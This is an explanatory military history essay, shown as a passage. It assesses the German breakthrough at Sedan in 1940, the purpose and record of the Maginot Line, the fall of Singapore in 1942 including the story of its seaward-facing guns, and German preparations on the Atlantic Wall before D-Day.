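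The economic historian Adam Tooze attributes the victory to the old principle of concentrating superior force at the decisive point, which the Germans applied at great risk. The distribution of forces supports his explanation. The Allies had more divisions, and Ng counts 3,254 French tanks at the front against about 2,500 German ones. But Army Group A had more than two-thirds of the German tanks, and at Sedan the attackers outnumbered the defenders about three to one. Geography also helped. The Channel was only a few hundred kilometres away, over good roads and through rich farmland, so the tanks could reach it before running out of supplies.

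The Germans could attempt to cross the Meuse because they had concentrated their forces, but luck played a large part in their success on 13 May. Guderian wrote that when he looked over the ground the next day, the success seemed almost a miracle. Hitler was so frightened for the southern flank that he ordered a halt on 17 May.

### How the gamble could have failed

Tooze thinks the Allied air forces could have reduced the advance to chaos by bombing the columns in the Ardennes. This was probably the best chance to stop the attack, because the vehicles could hardly leave the roads and the Allies had bombers available. They would have lost many aircraft, as they did in the raids on Maastricht, and commanders would have had to believe the first reports of the columns.

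The French had their next chance on the night of 13 May, when almost no German tanks had crossed the river. A prompt counterattack with tanks might have thrown Guderian's infantry back, though the French troops nearest to them were already running away. According to New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg*, the historian Lloyd Clark also thinks the French could have badly disrupted or even stopped the advance at several moments, but only if they had grouped their tanks with other arms in strong divisions, as the Germans had. Delaying the Germans at Sedan by even one day would have given French reinforcements more time to arrive. Germany would probably still have won there, but with heavier losses.

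A more cautious German advance could also have failed. If Guderian had obeyed Halder's order and waited for the infantry, Georges's divisions would have had time to assemble and the Seventh Army would have had time to return from the north. Breaking out early exposed Guderian's flank to Georges's divisions, but they were not ready to attack it together.

Germany sent all its armoured divisions into the offensive and committed almost all of its air force, losing 347 aircraft on the first day. The Allied air forces, by contrast, kept a large reserve for the long war they expected. If the columns had jammed in the Ardennes or the crossings had failed, the German army would have had no tanks left to meet an Allied counter-offensive.

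## Did the Maginot Line do what it was built to do?

In May 1940, German tanks crossed the Meuse at Sedan, just beyond the western end of the Maginot Line, the strongest fortifications in Europe. France had built the line along its frontier with Germany during the 1930s, and after the defeat its name became a joke about expensive and useless defences. Several historians have since replied that the line worked, because French planners wanted the Germans to go round it. Whether they are right depends on what the planners wanted from the line and how much money and how many men it took.

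### From Longuyon to the Rhine

The main line ran from Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, to Lauterbourg on the Rhine. In *What Was The Maginot Line?*, Passmore counts nineteen artillery forts (*gros ouvrages*, or large works) and thirty-two infantry forts (*petits ouvrages*) funded by laws of 1930 and 1934. Smaller concrete gun positions, called casemates, covered the ground between them. Further south, the French relied on the Rhine, with machine-gun casemates along the bank, and they built more forts facing Italy in the Alpine passes and on the coast.

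The Hackenberg, the largest fort, stood between the rivers Moselle and Nied on the most direct route from Germany to Paris. It cost over 170 million francs, not counting its guns, and had a crew of about a thousand. Its seventeen fighting blocks were scattered over a hill. Four of them had quick-firing 75 mm guns with a range of up to 12 kilometres, two had 135 mm howitzers, and the rest had anti-tank guns, mortars and machine guns. A small railway carried men and shells in through a tunnel up to 96 metres below the hilltop, and lifts and stairs led up to the blocks.

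An attacker therefore had to destroy the fort one block at a time, while the other blocks and the neighbouring forts shelled him. A crew deep underground could ask a neighbouring fort to shell the roof above them. French engineers had learned at Verdun that forts could survive heavy shelling if the garrison lived far enough down. But the tunnels were cold and damp and smelled of kitchens and latrines, and the soldiers called the resulting state of mind *bétonite*, or "concretitis".

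Other parts of the line were much weaker. The ground in the Saar valley was too wet for deep tunnels, and the French had seen little danger there while the neighbouring German territory was demilitarised. They planned to flood the valley and put blockhouses behind the water. West of Longuyon, the 1934 law paid for an extension that covered Montmédy with four widely spaced forts. The last, La Ferté, had no artillery of its own, only machine guns and anti-tank guns, and its rooms were too small for its crew. Between La Ferté and Sedan there were only blockhouses and fortified houses.

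France did not continue the big forts along the Belgian frontier, partly because Belgium was an ally until 1936 and feared that a French wall behind it would mean France intended to abandon it. Money was also short. The Musée du Génie, the French military engineers' museum at Angers, describes the works as a colossal project that the army finished quickly but cheaply, with serious cuts during the financial crisis of the 1930s.

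### Five billion francs

The Maginot Line cost about 5.3 billion francs according to Ng, and around six billion according to History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review*. By Ng's figures, the government approved 14 billion francs for arms in 1936, another 12 billion for artillery and anti-aircraft guns in 1938, and 65 billion in 1939 for 1940 to 1943. The forts cost about 6 per cent of the combined total for these three programmes.

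This comparison makes the line look cheaper than it was. France fell before it could spend most of the 65 billion, and the share is about a fifth when measured against the first two programmes alone. The franc also lost much of its value after 1936, so the earlier francs bought more. Until 1936, fortification was the only item in the army's budget with substantial multi-year funding, so the forts took a large share of the little money available.

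Spending on the Maginot Line is hard to blame for France's weakness in armour. Tanks bought in 1930 would have been obsolete by 1940, while the forts were not. France also had at least as many tanks as Germany when the fighting started, but too few armoured divisions to put them in. *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (Doughty, 1974) traces that shortage largely to politics. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a force of 100,000 professional soldiers with six armoured divisions. Many politicians distrusted professional armies as a danger to the republic and to peace, an objection that overshadowed the question of tanks and that a cheaper Maginot Line would not have removed.

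### What the planners wanted

France had about 39 million people to Germany's 70 million. Conscripts served only one year from 1928 until 1935, so the peacetime army mostly trained recruits, and the country needed two to three weeks to call up and organise its reservists. Marshal Philippe Pétain, then France's most respected soldier, expected the troops at the frontier to protect the rest of the army as it assembled. The forts were meant to guard this mobilisation against a surprise attack, let fewer men hold the north-east, and keep the Germans out of Alsace and Lorraine, which France had recovered in 1918 and whose mines and factories it needed.

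According to EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built*, Pétain expected the garrisons to hold the border while the army's mobile forces moved north to help the Belgians. French leaders believed that the line's strength would encourage Germany to attack Belgium, and they hoped such an attack would bring Britain into the war, as it had in 1914.

### The case for the line

Hughes (1971), in *To the Maginot Line*, rejected the usual view that fortifying the north-east had been a tragic mistake. She started from the problems France faced in 1918, a smaller population and uncertain allies, whereas most earlier writers had worked backwards from the defeat. Martin Alexander, a British historian of the French army, later complained that people who blame the line for the defeat treat it as a full explanation. Slater (2018), in *3 Graphics That Explain the Maginot Line*, summarises a stronger claim by Ariel Roth,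 that the line's main purpose was to discourage a direct attack and make the Germans come through the Low Countries, which would give the French army time to mobilise.

The events fit this argument well. None of the plans the Germans drew up between October 1939 and February 1940 directed their main effort against the big forts. They came through Belgium, where France wanted to fight, and met the best French divisions there. Those divisions held their own until the front to the south gave way. In *The Maginot Line*, Lyman, who used to teach the campaign to British officers, wrote that the biggest surprise in Passmore's book was that the French had meant the line to channel the enemy north.

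If that was its purpose, the line cannot be blamed for the French defeat on the Meuse. It closed one set of roads, and the generals defending the other roads made the mistakes.

### Would the Germans have gone through Belgium anyway?

The revisionists' argument works only if the forts changed what the Germans did. Halder's first plan gives some reason to doubt this, because he wanted air bases and a shield for the Ruhr, which required taking the Low Countries regardless of the forts in Lorraine. The open plains of Belgium also suited a large army better than the wooded hills of the Vosges, and the German army had marched through Belgium in 1914, before France had built any of these forts.

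But the march of 1914 was partly a way round an older belt of French forts from Verdun to Belfort. Without strong works in Lorraine, a German general in 1939 could at least have considered taking the shortest road to Paris, or making a second large attack there to hold French troops in place. The Germans took the forts seriously enough to train the 71st Infantry Division to assault them. So the line probably closed off an attack through Lorraine that the Germans had other good reasons not to make. It probably influenced their choice, but less than Roth's argument requires. Planning documents are unlikely to settle the point, because staffs seldom write down why they did not consider a plan.

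The line may have had more influence on the final choice of Sedan. To cut off the armies that France was sending north, Manstein needed his tanks to cross the Meuse as close as possible to the point where those armies pivoted, which was just beyond the last forts.

Channelling an attacker is useful only if the defender is ready on the route left open. Gamelin had prepared the northern half of that route, across the Belgian plain, and trusted the Ardennes forest to delay any attack further south. Slater has the same reservation about Roth's argument, which explains why the French expected an attack through Belgium but not why they overlooked a fast one through the Ardennes.

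Britain joined the war, as hoped, but it did so over Poland. Aspects of History's *The Maginot Line* credits the line with helping to guarantee British intervention by forcing the Germans through the Low Countries. But Britain had declared war in September 1939, and its army was already in France when the Germans entered Belgium. The argument was sensible in 1930, when nobody could count on the British. The line did help bring in the Belgians, if only because the Germans attacked them.

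Protecting mobilisation is the purpose historians dispute least. History Today's review says the line did this in September 1939, and the French did call up their army undisturbed. But most of the German army was in Poland that month and had no orders to attack France, so the forts did not have to stop anyone.

### Thirty-six divisions

The forts freed fewer troops for use elsewhere than their planners had hoped. By Passmore's figures, nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on the Maginot Line at any given time during the war, and all the best divisions did a tour there.

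Timing explains part of this. From September 1939 until the fighting in Norway began in April 1940, the frontier with Germany was the only place where French and German soldiers faced each other, so the army rotated its divisions through it for experience. By 10 May many of the best divisions were in the north, waiting to enter Belgium. The Spectator's *The greatest military folly of modern times* (2025) exaggerates in saying that most of the French army stayed behind on the line.

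A better measure is the number of divisions on the Maginot Line when the fighting began. Ng, following Frieser, gives 36 French divisions there and about 19 German ones opposite. Even if the forts had added nothing to French strength, 19 French divisions would have matched the Germans, and 17 could have gone elsewhere. Gamelin had only seven in reserve behind Sedan and the Ardennes. If the forts had made each defender worth three in the open, as in the ten-sector example, about seven divisions would have been enough to match the Germans.

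A French commander could not have gone so far. The Germans might have reinforced their side, the Saar valley needed ordinary troops because it had few forts, and the gaps between forts needed infantry, as the Belgians had found at Liège. Many of the French divisions were second-rate and could not have moved quickly. Even so, it is strange that the French had twice as many divisions as the enemy on the fortified part of their front. The forts needed few men. About 22,000 soldiers were still holding out in them at the end of the campaign, and most of the troops in the sector were never inside a fort.

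Historians give different reasons for the surplus of troops. Ng thinks that French propaganda about an impregnable line had made the army unwilling to risk any part of it. The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?* reports Passmore's view that the line was overmanned, and links this to a group of officers with an interest in fortification. The generals also kept troops near the line because they feared that the Germans would get behind it.

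### La Ferté

The 106 men in La Ferté met the first serious German attack on a Maginot fort. The 71st Division reached the area on 13 May, the same day the Germans crossed at Sedan, about half an hour's drive to the north-west. The fort depended on others for artillery. Two casemates beside it had one 75 mm gun each, and the next fort, Chesnois, had 75s within range. On the evening of 16 May, Chesnois fired 1,200 shells in seven hours.

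On 17 May the Germans took a hill that overlooked La Ferté, and the French abandoned the two casemates. The next afternoon a shell jammed the fort's only retractable turret in the raised position, facing the wrong way. In the early evening 21 cm howitzers pounded the fort, and 88 mm guns fired straight at its steel observation domes. The shelling flattened the barbed wire and left craters in which engineers could shelter. When it stopped, the engineers climbed onto the roof and blew open the domes and the turret with the same type of hollow charge used at Eben-Emael.

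Heavy tanks and two battalions of infantry tried to reach the fort that evening. The infantry started late, the tanks halted to wait for it, and German troops stopped the attack on the hill. The French ordered Chesnois to cease firing so that it would not hit the relief force, but only its fire could still clear the Germans off the fort's roof. Lieutenant Maurice Bourguignon, the fort's commander, asked several times for permission to leave, and his general refused. By the morning of the 19th nobody answered the telephone. Germans who searched the fort on 2 June found the crew dead in the gallery, most of them in gas masks, which do not protect against high concentrations of carbon monoxide. StrategyPage's *Book Review*, summarising Passmore's account, attributes the deaths to the attack and the failure of the ventilation.

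Ng cites the relief of La Ferté as proof of the line's hold on French generals. By his account, the heavy B-1 tanks came from the 3rd Armoured Division near Sedan while German armour was about to break through some ten miles away. He describes the attack on the fort as a diversion, and it seems to have worked. But the tanks' absence on the evening of 18 May can have made little difference at Sedan, because only about ten took part and Guderian had broken out two days before and was on his way to the Channel. The episode shows how much the French would commit to a small fort, but it does less to explain the breakthrough.

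### The line in June

After Dunkirk, the Germans broke the French front on the Somme and the Aisne and moved in behind the Maginot Line. The French command ordered a general retreat, and most of the field troops between the forts left in mid-June. On 14 June, the day German troops entered Paris, six German divisions attacked the Saar sector between Saint-Avold and Puttelange after a heavy bombardment, and the French there fell back.

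| Sector | What the French had built | German attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saar | Flooded ground, blockhouses and one small fort | Six divisions from 14 June | Germans broke through |
| Rhine near Colmar | Casemates and shelters along the river | Direct attack from 15 June | Most works lost in three days |
| Vosges | Casemates between three forts | Assaults on the casemates and forts | Casemate line broken, all three forts held |
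| Faulquemont | Five small forts with little artillery | Assaults after the field troops had left | Two forts fell, three held |
| Boulay | Large forts in the west, weaker works in the east | Assaults, some from the rear | Forts held |
| Thionville | The strongest group of large forts | Surrounded, with no serious attack | Forts held |

The Germans took none of the large artillery forts by assault. Most of the places they took lacked artillery cover from a neighbouring fort. In the Faulquemont sector, Einseling, a small fort with a single fighting block, beat off a determined attack on 21 June because Laudrefang, the next fort to the east, could support it. The armistice took effect on 25 June, and the remaining garrisons surrendered on French orders between 27 June and 2 July. On plaques at the fort of Schoenenbourg, its men are still described as having been "handed over" undefeated.

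The forts' resistance had little effect on the campaign. Those in the Vosges held, but could not hinder the Germans moving to the south of them. The Germans surrounded the armies that had stood behind the line as they tried to retreat. Passmore calls this the second-largest encirclement battle of the Second World War, after Kyiv in 1941. Critics later called the line "a rat trap for 500,000 men", which is unfair to the forts but fairly accurate about what happened to the field armies that stayed beside them too long.

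The Alpine forts did better. Italy declared war on 10 June and attacked later that month with some 22 divisions, about 300,000 men. StrategyPage records that their assaults on the southernmost forts failed. The Italians could attack only through a few high passes or along a narrow coast road, and they had only a few days of fighting before the armistice. Like Masséna at Torres Vedras, they could not go around the defences and had no good way through them. The Alpine defenders could still be outflanked, however, because German troops were coming down the Rhône valley behind them when the fighting ended.

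### The "Maginot mentality"

Many writers have blamed the line for making the French passive, so that they waited behind concrete while the Germans prepared a war of movement. Doughty's 1974 article has an early version of this argument, the "Maginot Line complex", which he defined as a deluded belief that the forts would protect France or at least give it time to mobilise. France did get time to mobilise, so that part of the belief was not a delusion.

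According to The Critic, the leaders of the Vichy regime, which governed France after its defeat, never blamed the defeat on the Maginot Line. De Gaulle's supporters did, because he had argued for mobile warfare and the forts were a good symbol of the politicians he had opposed. Vinen's *Bunker Mentality* gives the example of Pierre Mendès France, a politician who had joined the Free French air force and who, in a 1968 film interview, ridiculed the Parisian ladies who had raised money to plant roses along the line.

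Civilians had exaggerated ideas about the forts. According to EBSCO, most French citizens believed that the line ran all the way to the Channel, and History Today notes that the government sometimes misled them about its strength. Such faith is harder to find among the officers. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*, the page of Passmore's research project, says that fortification was always unpopular in the officer corps and that ambitious men regarded a posting to the forts as second-rate.

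Passmore's strongest evidence that the French army did not believe only in fixed defences is the Dyle-Breda plan. In May 1940, Gamelin sent his best troops forward to meet the enemy in the open instead of keeping them on the French frontier. Passmore traces the decision to a long quarrel among French generals about doctrine and says it owed much to a rejection of defensiveness. In the Historical Association's *Virtual Branch recording* (2026), he attributes the line's failure to strategic misjudgement, not to its design.

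This refutes the idea that the whole French army had a bunker mentality, but Passmore adds that the line's importance in the army's organisation hampered the advance into Belgium. Gamelin could have risked a bold move in the north if the forts had freed enough good divisions for a reserve behind Sedan.

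## Singapore 1942 and the guns said to face only the sea

Britain lost Singapore, a fortress with a similar reputation, twenty months after the fall of France. The island lies off the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula, and a causeway joins it to the mainland state of Johore. Between the wars the British built a large naval base on its northern shore and mounted heavy coastal guns to keep enemy ships away. In December 1941 a Japanese army landed far to the north, in Thailand and northern Malaya, and fought its way down the peninsula. It crossed from Johore in February 1942, and the garrison surrendered a week later. In the popular story, the guns pointed out to sea and could not turn to face the land.

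### How the story spread

People on the island were already telling a version of the story that the guns faced only the sea before the Japanese reached the causeway. In *Mr V. G. Bowden, Official Representative in Singapore* (1942), a cable of 23 January, Australia's envoy told his government that all the fixed defences faced the sea and none faced the mainland. His source was Keith Simmons, the general in charge of the fortress.

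Winston Churchill gave the idea a much larger audience. He had believed that Singapore was a fortress able to defend itself on every side. The International Churchill Society (2010) calls this a plain mistake, not least because the island's water came from the mainland. In his war memoirs he wrote that the lack of landward defences had no more occurred to him than the launch of a battleship without a bottom. He meant field works and forts, but readers could easily take him to mean the guns.

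Russell Braddon's prisoner-of-war memoir *The Naked Island* blames Major-General William Dobbie, who commanded in Malaya in the late 1930s. In a passage reproduced in Changi POW Art's *Malaya*, Dobbie assures an official that the north needs no fortification because nobody could get through the jungle. Dobbie's own 1938 paper contradicts this. The story about the guns has persisted despite such corrections. In 2011 a newspaper reader in Singapore wrote in to correct the film director Oliver Stone, who had repeated it.

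### Battery by battery

Singapore had five 15-inch guns, the calibre that British battleships carried. Each could fire an 879-kilogram shell nearly 34 kilometres. Three formed the Johore Battery at Changi, in the east of the island, and two formed the Buona Vista Battery in the south-west. Six 9.2-inch guns stood on two smaller islands, and there were many 6-inch guns.

Fort Siloso's *Johore 15 Inch BL Battery* quotes a signal that Malaya Command, the army's headquarters in Singapore, sent London on 26 January 1942, listing the compass bearings on which each 15-inch gun could reach the mainland. Gun 1 of the Johore Battery could reach only the south-eastern corner of Johore, on bearings of 67 to 100 degrees. Gun 2 could also fire between 293 and 300 degrees, and gun 3 between 292 and 315. Those narrow arcs took in Johore Bahru, the town at the far end of the causeway.

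The figures fit a swing of about 240 degrees for four of the five guns, centred roughly on the south, which would have left them unable to fire north. Gun 1 had an older mounting that turned through only 180 degrees, according to a British colonel's 1946 report on Fort Siloso. The National Library Board's *Johor Battery*, however, gives the three Changi guns 270 degrees and says the builders limited their swing out of consideration for the Sultan of Johore. It adds that in the last weeks engineers extended the rails of one gun so that it could turn full circle.

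| Battery | Guns | Reach towards the mainland | Fired at the Japanese army? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johore, at Changi | Three 15-inch | Two guns could reach Johore Bahru, the third only the south-east | Yes, about 194 shells |
| Buona Vista | Two 15-inch | Parts of the coast, but not Johore Bahru | Accounts disagree |
| Tekong | Three 9.2-inch | All round, though a crest limited one gun | Yes |
| Connaught, on what is now Sentosa | Three 9.2-inch | Fired inland across the island | Yes |
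| Sphinx, on Tekong | Two 6-inch | Southern coast of Johore | Yes |

Roots' *Johore Battery* records that the battery shelled Johore Bahru and the causeway from 5 to 12 February, and later fired into the fighting on the island. The Naval Historical Society of Australia says the Buona Vista guns also fired before the Japanese captured them on 10 February. Other accounts say they never fired, and that the retreating British wrecked them.

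The shells were a more serious problem than the mountings. Coastal gunners stocked armour-piercing shells, which have thick cases and relatively little explosive because they must pierce a ship's side before they burst. Many of those fired at infantry buried themselves in soft earth and did little harm. On 22 January Malaya Command had no 15-inch ammunition for land targets, and four days later it had found one high-explosive shell at the naval base. It asked for 250 more, along with 450 for the 9.2-inch guns, which had 25 each. None arrived before the surrender. The 6-inch guns had enough high explosive. Observers on the ground could also seldom see where the heavy shells fell.

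Fort Siloso's page concludes that high-explosive shells would probably not have stopped the Japanese, though they would have hurt them badly and might have delayed them. That seems about right, because five guns with 50 shells each could not have held a coastline, and gunners who cannot see their targets waste most of their fire whatever type of shell they use.

### A fleet in seventy days

The guns faced the sea because the British expected the danger to come from there. They decided to build the base in 1921, and for most of the next two decades they planned to send the fleet from home waters as soon as war with Japan broke out. In 1937 they allowed it 70 days to arrive. The nearest Japanese base was 1,800 miles away, so an enemy with only 70 days would have had to attack the island quickly from the sea. Heavy guns and a small garrison on the southern beaches looked sufficient against such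 an attack.

People doubted the plan almost from the start. According to the South African Military History Society, Jan Smuts predicted in 1924 that trouble would come in the Pacific when trouble in Europe had tied down the navy. In 1925 General Theodore Fraser, the commander at Singapore, predicted that an attacker would land in Siam (now Thailand) and march down the good road on the west side of the Malay Peninsula. His paper apparently never reached the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on defence.

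In November 1937 Arthur Percival, then the senior staff officer in Malaya, wrote a plan for capturing Singapore from the Japanese point of view, which he described in his official despatch (The London Gazette, 1948). He reasoned that the British fleet probably could not arrive within 70 days, so the Japanese would have time for a slow and deliberate campaign. They would first seize airfields in southern Thailand and north-eastern Malaya, the island of Penang and bases in Borneo before attacking Singapore. He asked for more aircraft, infantry and patrol craft, and bigger food stocks. He also concluded that the Japanese could now land far more than the raiding parties of about 200 men that earlier plans had assumed (reprinted in FEPOW Family's *Appendix A*).

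Dobbie took the same view in May 1938. He called an attack from the north "the greatest potential danger to the fortress", thought it possible even during the monsoon, and noted that infantry could get through most of the jungle. He had defensive sites surveyed in southern Johore, and troops later built some works along the Johore River.

Britain gradually backed away from its plan to send a fleet to Singapore. In 1939 it raised the time the garrison must hold out from 70 days to 180. In August 1940, with France beaten and the navy fully occupied, the Chiefs of Staff accepted that they could not send a fleet. Late in 1941 Churchill sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*, hoping to deter Japan, but without an aircraft carrier. Japanese aircraft sank both on 10 December, two days after the first landings.

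### A route foreseen and left open

Having given up on the fleet, the Chiefs of Staff decided to defend the whole of Malaya, mainly from the air. They set a target of 336 modern aircraft by the end of 1941. Commanders in the region asked for 566, but the Chiefs refused to exceed 336. When the Japanese attacked, about 160 aircraft were ready, many of them obsolete. Air Chief Marshal Robert Brooke-Popham, the commander-in-chief in the Far East, wrote in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1948) that he had regarded 336 as the "irreducible minimum". His superiors had told him that home defence, the Atlantic and the Middle East had priority over the Far East, and the Soviet Union was later given priority too.

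The army was also under strength. In April 1940 Percival's predecessor, Lionel Bond, had estimated that it needed about 40 infantry battalions and two tank regiments, or 25 battalions if the air force could do its part. By December 1941 the garrison numbered nearly 87,000 men but had only two-thirds of the infantry it needed and no tanks, according to COFEPOW's *The Campaign In Malaya*. The Japanese brought at least 200 tanks.

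The British mistake differed from the French one at Sedan. Gamelin had expected the main attack elsewhere, whereas British officers in Malaya described the Japanese route four years in advance. The government eventually agreed with them but did not fund the defences needed to close the route. Percival had a motive to blame London in his postwar despatch, but the papers of 1937 and 1938 support him on this point. He acknowledged that London might have lacked the men and money.

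Leaving Malaya weak was a defensible gamble while Britain was fighting Germany alone, and the International Churchill Society argues that Soviet survival mattered more to Britain than Singapore did. But the British handled the gamble badly because they carried out only half of their plan. They built airfields in the north and on the east coast for aircraft that never came, and the army spread out its brigades to guard them. The Japanese took the airfields within days and flew from them.

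### The northern shore

A shortage of money is a much weaker explanation for the missing defences on the island's northern shore. Wire, mines and timber obstacles cost very little compared with 336 aircraft, and the British had put them on the southern beaches. In his despatch, reproduced on FEPOW Family, a website for relatives of Far East prisoners of war, Percival acknowledges that they had built no defences on the northern and western shores before the war. The popular story is therefore closer to the truth about the beach defences than about the guns.

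The official explanation, also on FEPOW Family, is that the perimeter did not seem urgent while the base was being built, that other projects then took the labour, and that no time remained after December 1941. Brigadier Ivan Simson, the chief engineer, thought there was time. By his account, he spent more than two hours on 27 December urging Percival to fortify the northern shore, and Percival refused because he thought it would be bad for morale. Simson was defending his own record, but the shore still had almost no defences when the last troops crossed the causeway on 31 January.

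Percival had foreseen how the Japanese would reach Johore, and perhaps hoped to stop them there. Tired men did much of the digging on the island at night, within sight of Japanese observers across the strait. Work on an anti-tank ditch in the west began only around 3 February, according to 2/4th Machine Gun Battalion's *Singapore's Defence Plan*.

### Percival's guess and Yamashita's landing

Percival had to defend about 72 miles of coast with some 85,000 men, many of them clerks, drivers or untrained recruits. Lieutenant-General Tomoyuki Yamashita attacked with far fewer. Churchill said that 100,000 British troops surrendered to 30,000 Japanese. Percival answered in 1948, in a report preserved by Papers Past, that 200,000 Japanese had taken part, but he was counting the whole Malayan campaign. Later historians usually put the force that attacked the island at around 35,000.

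Percival decided to fight on the beaches because he thought the island too small for a battle in depth. He gave the north-eastern sector two divisions, six brigades in total, and the western sector three brigades, two Australian and one Indian. According to his despatch, his central reserve was a single Indian brigade of about 750 men. Roots' *World War 2 Trail Booklet* explains that Percival expected the attack in the north-east, while Japanese scouts found the north-west thinly held.

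Reports from the last two days conflicted about where the Japanese would land. On 6 February a reconnaissance aircraft saw Japanese warships and transports at anchor 250 miles to the north-east, which suggested a landing from the sea. On the night of 7 February two Australian patrols returned across the strait and reported large reinforcements in the rubber plantations opposite the western shore. Early on the 8th the Japanese occupied Pulau Ubin, an island in the strait off the north-eastern sector. Historians generally call this a feint, although Percival's account, in FEPOW Family's *Period of Preparation*, mentions it only as the reason he lost some useful observation posts. His divisions had been in the north-east for a week, so the occupation cannot have drawn them there, but it probably helped to keep them there.

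The Japanese shelled the western sector from early afternoon on 8 February and cut the telephone lines. Their first boats, carried overland from the west coast of Johore, came ashore at about 8.45 that evening. The 22nd Australian Brigade held 16,000 yards of mangrove and creeks there with three battalions and about 30 guns in support. Its machine-gunners sank or drove off many boats of the first wave, but calls for artillery fire went unanswered for some time, and nobody made proper use of the searchlights. By Percival's figures in FEPOW Family's *Attack on Singapore*, 13,000 Japanese landed during the night and 10,000 soon after dawn.

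Some way behind the beaches, the land between two rivers narrows to only 3,000 yards. The same brigade would have been five times as dense there, but the Japanese could have landed unopposed. Percival preferred to meet them in their boats. Either choice depended on help arriving quickly. Around midnight the Australian battalions tried to fall back and lost touch with one another in the dark, and by eight in the morning the Japanese were attacking Tengah airfield, several kilometres inland.

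Percival did not decide until 8.30, nearly twelve hours after the first landing, that no attack was coming in the north-east. He then ordered his reserve to move, and it arrived around midday. The reserve had only 750 men, so a faster decision would have helped little. The much larger force in the north-east mostly stayed where it was that day. Percival's despatch suggests that he had correctly predicted a campaign of two months but could not identify the main attack on the night of the first landing.

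### The last week

On the evening of 9 February the Japanese landed again, near the causeway. Just after midnight Percival sent his senior officers a secret plan for a last perimeter around the town, so that they would know his intentions if the front collapsed. An Australian brigadier took it as an order to withdraw, and on the 10th the British lost the last good line in the west. The perimeter left out Changi, and on 12 February the gunners there fired off what ammunition they could and blew up the Johore Battery.

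Singapore town was full of refugees, and the Japanese soon controlled the reservoirs. Engineers could not repair the broken mains fast enough to stop the loss of water, and food, petrol and shells for the field guns were also short. On 15 February Percival surrendered at Yamashita's headquarters, 69 days after the first landings and one day short of the 70 that planners in 1937 had asked the garrison to hold out.

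Yamashita later described his attack as a bluff. He was short of shells and feared the British would find out how few men he had, so he insisted on an immediate surrender. A determined counterattack might have put him in difficulty, but Percival had heard from his officers that morning that their troops could not make one.

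## The Atlantic Wall and the guess about the landing site, 1942 to 1944

Percival had 72 miles of coast to defend at Singapore and guessed wrong about where the Japanese would land. By 1942 Germany had a much longer coast to defend, running along western Europe from Norway to the Spanish border, and its generals expected the British and Americans to land somewhere on it. Hitler ordered large-scale fortification in March 1942, and work continued until the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. German propagandists called the fortifications the Atlantic Wall.

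### What the Germans built

Hitler wanted the Atlantic Wall to save troops for the Russian front, according to *The Germans in France, 1940-1944*, a chapter of the Canadian army's official history. In August 1942 Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the German armies in France and the Low Countries, ordered 15,000 permanent installations for the coming winter. By July 1943 workers had finished or started about 8,000.

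The Atlantic Wall used 17 million cubic metres of concrete and 1.2 million tons of steel, according to Goodlad's *Hitler's Fortress Europe*. The steel was about 5 per cent of Germany's annual output. More than 200,000 people, many of them forced labourers, worked on the wall, and they also had to build submarine shelters and flying-bomb launch sites. The coast from the Netherlands to Spain alone is some 1,200 miles long, so a continuous barrier was not feasible. In October 1943 General Hans von Salmuth complained that the wall was a thin cord "with a few small knots at isolated points".

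Salmuth was exaggerating, and most of the knots were in his own sector. His Fifteenth Army held the coast from the Dutch border to just past the mouth of the Seine, including the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Seventh Army held most of Normandy and all of Brittany. Vannoy, a writer for Warfare History Network, gives the number of heavy-gun emplacements in each area. *German Defense Measures, 1944* (Harrison 1951), part of the US Army's official history, gives the figures for guns under concrete at the end of April 1944.

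| | Fifteenth Army's coast | Seventh Army's coast |
|---|---|---|
| Emplacements for guns of 150 mm or more | 495 | About 200 |
| Coastal guns under concrete | 93 of 132 | 27 of 47 (Normandy only) |
| Fixed anti-tank guns under concrete | 16 of 82 | None of 9 |
| Infantry divisions on or near the coast | 18 | 11 to 14, depending on the count |

Normandy's coastal guns were nearly as well protected as those further east, but there were far fewer of them. The infantry positions were in a worse state. In late May the corps that held Normandy thought its building programme was only half complete. It needed 240 carloads of cement a day but had received only 47 in three days, because Allied bombers were wrecking the French railways.

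In November 1943 Hitler sent Field Marshal Erwin Rommel to inspect the coast, and in January gave him command of the Fifteenth and Seventh Armies under Rundstedt. Rommel tripled the number of mines in the coastal zone to five or six million, but he thought he needed at least fifty million. One division in Normandy needed ten million for its sector and received about ten thousand. Its men cut stakes for beach obstacles by hand in a forest ten or twelve miles inland and hauled them to the sea by cart.

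Rundstedt had also ordered a second line a few kilometres behind the beaches. By March the corps in Normandy had only 31 of its 88 planned positions ready, and in April Rommel stopped most of the work so his men could concentrate on the shore. Between the rivers Orne and Vire, where four of the five Allied landings took place, the strongpoints stood about 1,200 metres apart with very little behind them.

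### Why the Germans expected Calais

The Pas de Calais offered an invader the shortest crossing and the most time for fighter aircraft over the beaches. According to HistoryNet, it was also close to the port of Antwerp, with flat country towards the Ruhr. In a report of October 1943, Rundstedt named the narrow part of the Channel as the most likely place for a landing, even though the defences were strongest there.

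This explained well where the Allies would have landed on an undefended coast. But every gun the Germans added at Calais made Normandy more attractive by comparison, and Rundstedt's own tanks had gone round the strongest French forts in 1940. According to *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002), a US Army War College paper, Rommel eventually reported in late May that the Allies were unlikely to get ashore in the Pas de Calais because of its strong defences, but could do so in Normandy.

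In August 1942 a mainly Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe. The Germans beat off the raid, which strengthened Hitler's belief that fortifications could stop a landing on the beaches. The raid also showed the Allies how hard it was to seize a defended port, so they decided to land on open beaches and bring their harbours with them. *Why Normandy Still Matters* (Greenwald, 2019) says that 45,000 men spent eight months building two floating harbours. German intelligence never found out about them and kept assuming that the Allies would need a large port at once.

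Some Germans considered Normandy. In March 1944 Hitler suddenly decided that the Allies would land in Brittany or on the Cotentin, the peninsula that ends at Cherbourg. Harrison found no record of his reasons. Admiral Theodor Krancke, who commanded the navy in the west, noticed in April that Allied aircraft were concentrating on coastal batteries and radar between Boulogne and Cherbourg. In May the Germans sent a division and a parachute regiment to the Cotentin, where two American airborne divisions landed a month later. But Rommel and Rundstedt expected only a secondary airborne attack there.

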